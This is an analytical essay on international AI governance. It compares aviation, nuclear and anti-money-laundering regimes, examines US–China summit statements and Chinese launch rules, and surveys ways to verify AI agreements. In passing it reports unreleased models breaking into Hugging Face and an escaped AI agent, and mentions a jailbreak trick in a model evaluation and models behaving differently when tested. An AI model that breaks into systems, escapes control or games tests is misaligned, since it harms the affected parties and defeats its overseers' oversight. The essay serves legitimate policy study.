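Aviation shows how a body can rely on its members to enforce its standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts safety standards, each state certifies its own aircraft and pilots, and other states must recognise those certificates if they meet the standards. ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but only its members can ground a plane. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's supervision fell short of ICAO's standards, lowered the country's safety rating and stopped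 Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023.

AI developers want foreign customers as much as airlines do, so the same pressure could work on the countries that host them. But researchers have no agreed test that shows a frontier model to be safe, whereas engineers know how to test a wing. Foreign models are also harder to control at the border than aircraft, which have to land at an airport where officials can meet them. Users can reach a model over the internet, or download it if the developer has published the weights.

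Supporters of a strong AI institution usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind, as Støre did. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count it, seal containers, check cameras and take samples. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the Council can impose sanctions. States agreed to this partly in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

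An AI inspector would have less to count than a nuclear inspector. Uranium is scarce and leaves traces, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since few companies can make them and running large numbers of them takes a lot of electricity. Under the nuclear system, the five recognised nuclear powers also don't have to accept the full inspections that other states do. If states gave the leading AI powers the same privilege, the two countries where most frontier developers work could refuse full inspections.

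The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) fights money laundering without a treaty or inspectors of its own. The G7 governments created it in 1989, and it has since expanded to include China. Experts from some members review another member's laws and the number of cases its authorities have brought, then publish ratings. The FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", and banks around the world then treat business with them as riskier. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

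Peer review of the kind run by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) suits AI in one respect, because it can judge a system that relies on prosecutors. Reviewers of the United States could ask how many AI cases the DOJ had brought, and they would find that federal law contains no general duty to test a model. The US and Chinese governments already accept such reviews. But AI has no equivalent of the banks that act on the FATF's listings, unless chip suppliers, cloud companies or insurers took on that role. Listing also tends to fall on smaller countries. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF has never put it on the grey list.

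### Certifying states instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) combine parts of the aviation and money-laundering systems in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would certify "jurisdictions", meaning states or other territories with their own laws, rather than companies or models. It would work roughly like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for how a government should regulate AI, for example that it must have dangerous models tested before release.
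2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the state. It looks at the law, the regulator's staff and the record of enforcement, and leaves individual companies to the regulator.
4. If the state passes, the organisation certifies it. If not, the state learns what to fix.
5. Certified states refuse to import AI products, or goods made with them, from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export what AI developers need, above all advanced chips.

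Suppose a developer dislikes the rules in a certified country and moves to one without any. Its new host fails the audit, so customers in certified countries can no longer buy the developer's products, and suppliers there can no longer sell it chips. Having lost most of its customers and hardware, the developer has a reason either to move back or to press its new host to adopt the standards. Companies that never moved have a similar reason to want their own government to keep its certificate.

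The proposal leaves punishment to national authorities, where it already works. If certified, the United States could still rely on the DOJ to prosecute, but it would need a testing law for prosecutors to enforce.

The weak point is the last step, the import ban, which depends on who joins. If the United States stayed out, Europe would have to ban American models that its companies use every day, and few governments would go through with that. Governments outside the United States would have some leverage over hardware, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But Taiwan and the Netherlands both rely on American military protection, so neither is likely to cut off American developers. An import ban also does little about published weights. And the proposal covers only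 civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military's own systems.

### Why involve everyone?

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, AI developers asked the UN Security Council for help. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, quick incident reports and secure channels for sharing information about threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also asked for stronger standards on disclosing incidents, but warned against decisions based on fear and said the biggest risk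 was powerful AI in too few hands.

The companies have a commercial interest in a global standard because it would also bind their competitors. That doesn't make the argument for one wrong, since only rules that reach a foreign rival can remove the worry that it will release first.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, told the same meeting that the threat was one "that none can contain alone", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). By itself, this is a better argument for cooperation than for a world body, since a deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. However, the victims could be anywhere, and so could people who run published model weights, so a hospital in Nairobi needs warnings about the threat as much as one in Chengdu does.

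An international body can gain legitimacy more easily than two states can. At the launch of WAICO, António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Many governments also depend on models that they cannot inspect or audit, and an international body with its own testers could tell them what they cannot find out themselves. But participation costs money, and Zambia abstained in November's vote because nobody had secured funds for poor countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

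A common minimum standard would also leave careless developers with fewer places to go. Two states can hold their own companies to a rule, but they can't easily stop a third state from attracting those companies with lax laws and cheap electricity, at least while their chip makers are free to sell chips there.

An international body may add most to a deal between rivals by carrying out inspections. China and the United States would be very unlikely to let each other's officials inspect their laboratories. Both might accept inspectors from countries such as Brazil and Switzerland who worked for an international agency and answered to its director.

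### Slow, weak and easy to block

The US government rejects most of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and that each country should legislate for its own people (News, *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Trump repeated the objection on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Xi asked him to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

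Kratsios's objection about sovereignty is strong against a body that makes law for the whole world, but much weaker against certification, under which parliaments still write the law and the organisation only checks it against a minimum the state has accepted. The objection also depends on national legislatures acting, which Congress has yet to do.

Diplomacy is slow. The Stimson Center says the Security Council must deal with technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form", and governments have put off UN talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru. But governments can move quickly after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing in public until Swedish technicians had detected the radiation two days later. By late October, a treaty was in force obliging states to give early notice of nuclear accidents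 that could affect other countries. An early-notice treaty for AI would be about as simple. Governments signed the nuclear treaty only after a disaster, but the precedent suggests that negotiators could usefully have a draft ready, and that they can leave technical details to a committee that updates them without a new treaty.

The United States and China can each veto any binding decision of the Security Council, so neither need fear its sanctions. States can avoid this problem by founding a body outside the Council with ordinary voting rules, like those of ICAO's council, which adopts standards by a two-thirds majority. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has asked instead for a "consensus-based" system, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). Strict consensus would give every member a veto. No voting rule can make a state join, either. An international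 body would have little besides publicity and trade to use against the most powerful countries, and the case of the FATF shows that it might use even those gently.

A smaller club might be easier to set up. Lovelace told the General Assembly that Washington would support "like-minded nations working together", although she was talking about promoting AI rather than restraining it. The FATF began as a club of rich democracies and their partners and later grew. Such a club could agree on stricter standards than the UN could, and authoritarian governments would have no vote in it at first. But it would lack much of the legitimacy that Guterres wants, and it would leave out China for some years.

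An international agency could leak secrets, because it employs people from many countries, some of whom may report to their governments as well as to their director. In 1999 US officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. An agency that held the weights of a frontier model, or a list of unrepaired flaws in common software, would be an obvious target for spies. Certification reduces the problem, because auditors would mostly examine the national regulator and wouldn't need to see the weights. But they would have to trust the regulator's tests to some extent, or watch it repeat a few.

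The remaining issue is the American lead, which is probably what matters most to Trump. A rule that delays everyone equally would hardly affect it, but chips are a harder problem. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to stay ahead, whether or not Chinese laboratories are careful. Under certification, China could expect to buy them if its laboratories were careful. Beijing would have little reason to submit to audits that brought it no chips, and Washington would not want to join a scheme that obliged it to sell them. Negotiators could avoid this conflict by tying the certificate only to market access and leaving each government free to restrict chips. China would then gain customers abroad but no chips, and it is hard to say whether that would persuade it to join.

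## Does China share the approach the US president attributed to it?

China would have reason to accept outside audits only if it wanted rules for AI. Trump implied that it does not want them when he wrote that leaving AI "exactly where it is" was "China's position also".

His claim could mean that China opposes slowing AI development, opposes new rules at home, or opposes rules between states. A government can hold any one of these views without the others, and the evidence about China differs for each.

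### Slowing down, rules at home, rules between states

Trump is probably right that Beijing doesn't want to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies slow the growth of their models' abilities. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition". Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* presents his statement as a reply to Trump, who had just accused critics of AI of helping China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports instead that Chinese leaders and state-backed media were attacking Amodei, whose warnings they saw as a tactic to give the United States an advantage.

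Other Chinese statements also suggest that Beijing wants more AI rather than less. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) lists the right of all countries to develop AI among China's principles for governing it. China does not explicitly reject a pause in any of these statements, so this part of Trump's claim is a reasonable inference about Beijing's interests rather than a position it has announced.

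The US president's claim is wrong about China's domestic rules. 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Xi backed AI laws and regulations, technical monitoring, and systems for early warning and emergency response. His government has been writing AI rules since 2022, but it has been slower to write a general AI law. The Chinese cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft of such a law, while the plan for 2025 mentioned only legislation for AI's "healthy development".

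China's statements about rules between states contradict Trump, but its conduct is more mixed. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Guo said the two countries needed to work together to "improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China voted for the UN's scientific panel, founded an AI organisation of its own, and in February 2025 signed a summit statement on AI in Paris that the United States refused to sign. But none of these steps obliges a Chinese laboratory to do anything. China also did not endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, backed in Seoul in September 2024.

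So China supports international forums and principles but has yet to accept a binding limit on frontier models. Trump objects even to many such forums and principles. On 19 November, at a session in Shenzhen that Xi chaired, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would also cover strict domestic rules, where he and Xi differ most. He probably said "globalist", since the longer transcript in The Daily Jagran also uses that word.

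### What each government put in writing

After a summit, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. If the same sentence appears in both, officials probably negotiated it. A point that only one side reports may be a real agreement that the other prefers not to mention, or it may be a hope or a misunderstanding.

The table compares the two sides' accounts of the September and November meetings. The American wording for September comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, and most of the Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The November entries rely on reported remarks and Chinese state media.

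| Point | American account | Chinese account | Did Beijing confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Yes, under another name |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Yes, with a small difference |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Yes |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American choice | Left unanswered |
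| Leaving AI "exactly where it is" | China's position too, Trump wrote before the talks | AI "must be kept under human control" | Left unanswered |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Reportedly agreed, with no list | Coordination against safety risks | Worded differently |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI "always remains under human control" | Left unanswered |

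The September sentences on the dialogue and the channel are almost identical, including the plan to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Washington seems to have changed the name late. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still calling it the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" on the Monday before the summit, a day before Trump announced the new name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*.

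The dispute over what to call AI shows how a polite reaction can turn into a claimed agreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, "super intelligence", and the White House then announced that the two leaders had agreed on it. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description. Beijing's own documents still use "AI". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson suggests that the parties keep talking "to seek consensus", which implies that they had not reached one. The claim that the US approach is "China's position also" may likewise rest on a polite reaction.

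Xi spoke within hours of Trump's post and did not endorse it. At the welcome ceremony he said the two countries had a "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". In the talks he proposed that they "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Xi's silence on the post proves little, because guests seldom correct their hosts in public, but his proposal for joint prevention suggests that he wants some guardrails.

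They also differed on how closely to work together. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", while Trump, who said the US led by a year or more, did not want to open up, according to CBS News.

Beijing also did not adopt any counterpart to "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Chinese list of outcomes mentions law enforcement only in connection with drugs, reporting joint cases and dozens of arrests in the two countries. The item on AI does not mention police or prosecutors.

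The November meeting left less in writing. Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions, but no Chinese account matches his, and Global Times mentions human control only alongside AI's safety risks. Xi had already used the same phrase in the summer and in September, so its use in November doesn't confirm a new promise about weapons. The phrase applies to all AI, not just military decisions, but it may require less than Bessent's version, since a company could claim to control a chatbot simply because it can switch the chatbot off.

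Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations found a similar pattern in the two readouts of the May summit. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" because both sides claimed stability but meant different things by it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side in earlier talks on AI, ahead of the agencies that usually negotiate technical questions, and China seemed to treat the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship. The Americans concentrated on national security and the governance of the technology. If China's priorities are still the same, it may count a friendly meeting as a success even when the meeting settles nothing about AI.

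### What Chinese companies must do before a launch

Chinese companies face more restrictions than American companies do on AI services offered to the public, although Trump's warnings that regulation would make the United States lose its lead suggest that China has no comparable restrictions.

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services such as chatbots and image generators that people in mainland China can use. If a service could influence public opinion, as nearly any popular chatbot could, the provider needs a security assessment and must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this works as follows:

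1. The company tests its model with a large bank of questions. A technical document of February 2024 asks for at least 2,000 questions. In a random sample of at least 1,000, people checking the answers must find 90% or more acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.
2. The CAC's provincial office reviews the results and tries out the model itself.
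3. The CAC's central office decides whether to accept the filing, and the regulator publishes the names of the services that pass. By the end of March 2025 there were 346.

This is called a filing under Chinese law, but a company that launches without one may be ordered to stop, so it works much like prior approval. American federal law has no equivalent for chatbots.

Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. One label must be visible or audible to people, and another must be in the file's metadata, which platforms must check. On 15 July 2026, rules took effect for services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South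 China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents, which suggests that the companies expected the authorities to enforce the rules.

In June 2025 the CAC said that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. These are the regulator's own figures, and "dealt with" can mean many things, but it would still be hard to describe Chinese companies as unregulated.

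Even if both governments wanted to leave their rules unchanged, their systems would remain very different, because a Chinese chatbot would still need official clearance and an American one would not.

### What the Chinese rules leave out

Trump's claim is more accurate about frontier risk, the danger that the most capable models could help someone build a biological weapon, break into critical networks or escape human control. The Chinese tests mostly concern what a model tells the public. Examiners look for content that undermines "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes someone's rights. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking.

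The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company has not turned into a service for the Chinese public. If the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the measures would not have applied, though China's cybersecurity law would still have prohibited the break-in. Rules on services are poorly suited to developers that publish their models' weights, as many Chinese companies do.

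Chinese institutions have thought about these dangers. The national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Seventeen Chinese companies made joint safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It proposes "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.

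All of this is voluntary, much like the American testing scheme of June 2026 and the White House Accord. Neither government makes its companies prove that an unreleased model is safe in these respects, so the president's phrase "China's position also" roughly describes current practice. That may change soon. The CAC and six other agencies issued the 2023 measures only three months after publishing a draft, and they could make frontier tests a condition of filing without a new law. Congress would probably need much longer to impose a similar requirement.

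There is apparently no public case of Chinese regulators holding back a model because it was too good at hacking or biology. This is only weak evidence that they never have, because the CAC publishes the names of services it accepts but does not routinely explain refusals.

### Why a promise to change nothing proves little

If Xi had said in September that he, too, would leave AI exactly where it is, it would be hard to say what would break that promise. "It" could mean the technology, which every new model changes, or the rules, which Washington soon changed with limits on remote access to chips in November and DOJ guidance in December. The post was so vague that nobody accused the United States of breaking its word.

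In "On Compliance" (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their international agreements. Governments mostly sign treaties that suit their interests and feel some obligation to honour them, and their officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep reconsidering it. Chayes and Chayes attributed most failures to comply to ambiguous texts, a lack of money or skill, or the time that change takes, and fewer to deliberate cheating. They therefore put more faith in openness, technical help and dispute settlement than in sanctions.

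George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom agreed in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996) that compliance is high, but thought this might show only that states avoid difficult promises. They measured the *depth* of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires nothing new has no depth, and everyone complies. As an agreement gets deeper, each party usually gains more by cheating, so a stronger threat of punishment is needed to deter cheating.

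A promise to leave AI as it is requires almost no change in a government's behaviour, so keeping it is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing sincerely shares Washington's approach. A sincere government and an insincere one would both keep the promise, because neither would have to do anything. After seeing it kept, the observer should still put the chance at 50%.

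Suppose both governments promise to hold back every frontier model for 30 days of testing, and that a sincere government would keep this promise 95% of the time, because accidents happen, and an insincere one only 30% of the time. An observer who sees Beijing keep it should raise the estimated chance that Beijing is sincere from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. Compliance is informative only if an insincere government would probably have broken the promise.

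Shallow agreements can become deeper, which gave Chayes and Chayes a good answer to the charge of shallowness. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, yet two years later the Montreal Protocol required countries to cut production of the worst ones. Downs and his colleagues could point out that the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so the deeper agreement came with a threat. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing may develop in the same way, but if the two governments keep their present promises, that would not show that either would keep harder ones.

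Chayes and Chayes are the better guides for judging failures, since a warning about an escaped AI agent may arrive late because the developer was slow rather than because Washington acted in bad faith.

### Actor, act, threshold and date

The history of oil tanker rules shows that compliance with a treaty depends heavily on what exactly states have promised. Early treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and crews often ignored the limits because they were hard to catch. Later rules required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found in 1994 that owners almost always complied, although the tanks were expensive. An inspector could see in port whether a ship had them, and a ship without them could have trouble getting certified or insured.

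A claim about AI can be checked only if it specifies who will act, what they will do, by what date, and at what threshold the duty begins. As the table shows, each of the claims from the autumn of 2026 lacks at least one of these. The last row is an invented example that has all four.

| Claim | Actor | Act | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is China's position also" | China, with no body named | Leave "it" where it is | None | None |
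| The next exchange on AI | Both governments | An "exchange", undefined | One is enough | November 2026 |
| Humans in military decisions | Both armed forces, presumably | Involve a person | "Major" actions, undefined | None |
| Invented example | The CAC | Test a model's hacking skills before accepting its filing | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations | From 1 July 2027 |

A promise needs to specify who is bound by it, because one made by the Cyberspace Administration of China would not bind the Chinese army. It also needs a threshold, or the two sides could argue indefinitely about which models it covers. The threshold in the invented example comes from California's SB 53, which uses the same amount of computing to define a frontier developer. Finally, the promise needs a date, because without one a government could do nothing and never miss a deadline.

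The promise of a November exchange comes closest to a specific commitment, because it names both parties and a month. The Korea Times took it to refer to the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. That meeting, on 19 November, fulfilled the promise if a conversation between the leaders counts, but not if the promise meant a working session of officials.

Trump could make his claim testable by predicting, for example, that no Chinese ministry will issue a rule before the end of 2027 that makes a developer delay a frontier model for safety reasons. One such rule on the CAC's website would then prove him wrong.

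## How can one state check what another does with AI?

Anyone can see online whether China's internet regulator has published a new rule, but finding out whether a laboratory in Shanghai obeys it is much harder. Beijing has the same difficulty with laboratories in California. A government that relies on another's promise therefore needs a way to verify it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists three things to verify: where the other side's AI chips are, how it uses them, and what the AI systems trained on them can do. The first is the easiest to establish, because chips are physical objects.

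### Why a model is harder to find than a missile

Inspectors have no measurement for AI like the one they used to enforce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. An AI model is a file of numbers, and the computers running a forbidden model look much like computers running a weather forecast.

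Finding a state's AI chips doesn't show what it does with them, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for arms control in general, where states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Counting the chips in a data centre shows only how much computing its owner could do, whereas an observer who counted missiles during the Cold War knew most of what a missile treaty covered. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, concludes that satellites and spies alone cannot reliably show whether a state follows detailed rules on building and using AI.

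It is also hard for a state to prove that it has no secret team training a model, because it would have to account for every place where such a team might work. Harack and colleagues suggest starting from a known total of chips. If a country owns a million chips and can show what 950,000 of them were doing, a secret project could have used at most 50,000. Somebody also has to check the total, since any hidden chips would raise that limit.

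AI is still easier to check than some other software. A few people can write a cyber weapon on ordinary computers, which is one reason states struggle to check promises about hacking, such as the one the United States and China exchanged in 2015. According to Harack and colleagues, training even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars in 2025, and the most powerful systems needed large, visible infrastructure.

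### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals so seldom limit their weapons, since a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side look. The paper argues that states often refuse because inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also notice how best to attack it.

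For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the rivals keep arming even though an agreement would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in three cases, which account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the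 building of the largest warships, which spies could track. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without visiting the other.

The trade-off is in one way worse for AI than for missiles, because an inspector could take a model away by copying its weights. Armed forces may also want to hide where their chips are, because an enemy could attack the chips.

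Harack and colleagues nevertheless think that AI could avoid the worst of the problem, because a computer can do much of the inspecting. The two governments would agree on a test program, run it on the secret model inside a sealed data centre, and receive little more than a pass or a fail. They say that earlier pessimists, including Vaynman and Volpe, had not examined such tools. Harack (2026) makes the case again for a wider audience in *AI Verification*. The reply is fair in principle, but in practice each government would have to trust that the data centre was secure against some of the world's best hackers.

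Rivals do not always begin arms control with intrusive inspections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible. In her account, states that used to rely on informal understandings then tend to choose lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take the risk of agreeing to intensive checks. Washington and Beijing have relied on informal understandings about AI, so if she is right, light monitoring is their more likely next step.

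### What a state can learn without permission

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Akash Wasil and colleagues sort the methods by what they require from the other state: little or no access, its consent, or rules on its hardware. The table roughly follows that order.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and open sources | Large data centres and their rough size | What the chips compute; small or disguised sites | Little that was secret | In use |
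| Tests of released models | What a public model can do and what it refuses | Unreleased models; how the developer trained it | Some of the test questions | In use |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Anything insiders know | Projects run by a few loyal people | Sources, and any other secrets they know | Available now, with unknown reliability |
| Chip accounting | Who owns most of the chips | Untraced chips; what any chip computes | The size of each owner's stock | Partial; a full register needs chip makers' help |
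| Inspection of sites and training records | Whether a declared site does the declared work | Undeclared sites | Possibly weights, methods and customers' data | Human visits could start soon; confidential checks need years |
| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic or power use | Undeclared chips | Little, if the devices are secure | Mostly unbuilt |
| Features built into chips | The most detailed record of a chip's work | Undeclared chips, and older ones without the features | Little, if nobody can hack them | Basic versions exist; trustworthy ones do not |

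*Satellites* are good at finding data centres above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure the size of data centres in H100s, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and a site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small number, but the physical explanation is convincing. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

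All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they consider one with close to 100,000 difficult to hide. Electricity records might help, but the local power company would have to hand them over, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

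*Tests of released models* need no permission when the developer has published the weights. In September 2025 CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the evaluation. The US government has an interest in the result, but anyone with the weights can repeat such a test, which makes bias easier to expose.

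An evaluation like this could show that a state had broken a promise about the models its companies release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, identifies three gaps: a state may use its most dangerous models in secret, a dishonest developer may recognise the test and make the model behave better, and a model's answers do not reveal how the developer trained it. The secret models are probably the biggest gap. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so no Chinese tester could have examined them beforehand.

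*Whistleblowers* can report on almost anything, and a programme for them needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues think its success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A frontier training run usually involves a large staff, which makes a report more likely. But an engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret project may go to prison for it in either country. An agreement could reduce that risk by setting up a confidential office that accepts reports only about breaches of the agreement, though a government that meant to cheat might still punish anyone who used the office.

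Spies face fewer legal constraints, but their findings are hard to use. A government that accuses a rival based on a secret source may have to reveal that source to be believed, and would then lose it. Harack and colleagues note that the government may prefer to say nothing.

*Chip accounting* starts at the factories. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their main components, so states could agree to track every new chip from production to the data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research institute Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million of them worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It had located facilities holding only 15%, though it searched only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China.

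Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the total, but enough to fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each. A chip register could still do a lot to stop the hidden stock from growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registers highly for use in a treaty, along with site inspections, power monitoring and supply chain controls, because nuclear inspectors already do similar things.

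### What takes the other side's help

Outsiders cannot learn what a data centre computes without its owner's cooperation. Much of the current work on verification builds on the design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer keeps enough records to prove how its training run produced those weights, and monitors track the chip supply chain so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock of chips.

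Later proposals add ways to keep the developer's secrets. Put together, a check could run like this:

1. The developer declares which chips it used, for how long and for what.
2. While the chips work, equipment records digital fingerprints of the data. A fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone changes them.
3. Inspectors choose some parts of the declared work at random.
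4. The developer supplies the data for those parts to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected, where a computer confirms that they match the fingerprints and repeats the work.
5. Inspectors compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in that time.

The last step catches work the developer left out. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 900,000 chip-days, and the developer proves what it did with 800,000 of them. The missing 100,000 could be repairs and idle time, or ten days of secret training on every chip at the site. Power meters would help distinguish the two, because idle chips use much less electricity.

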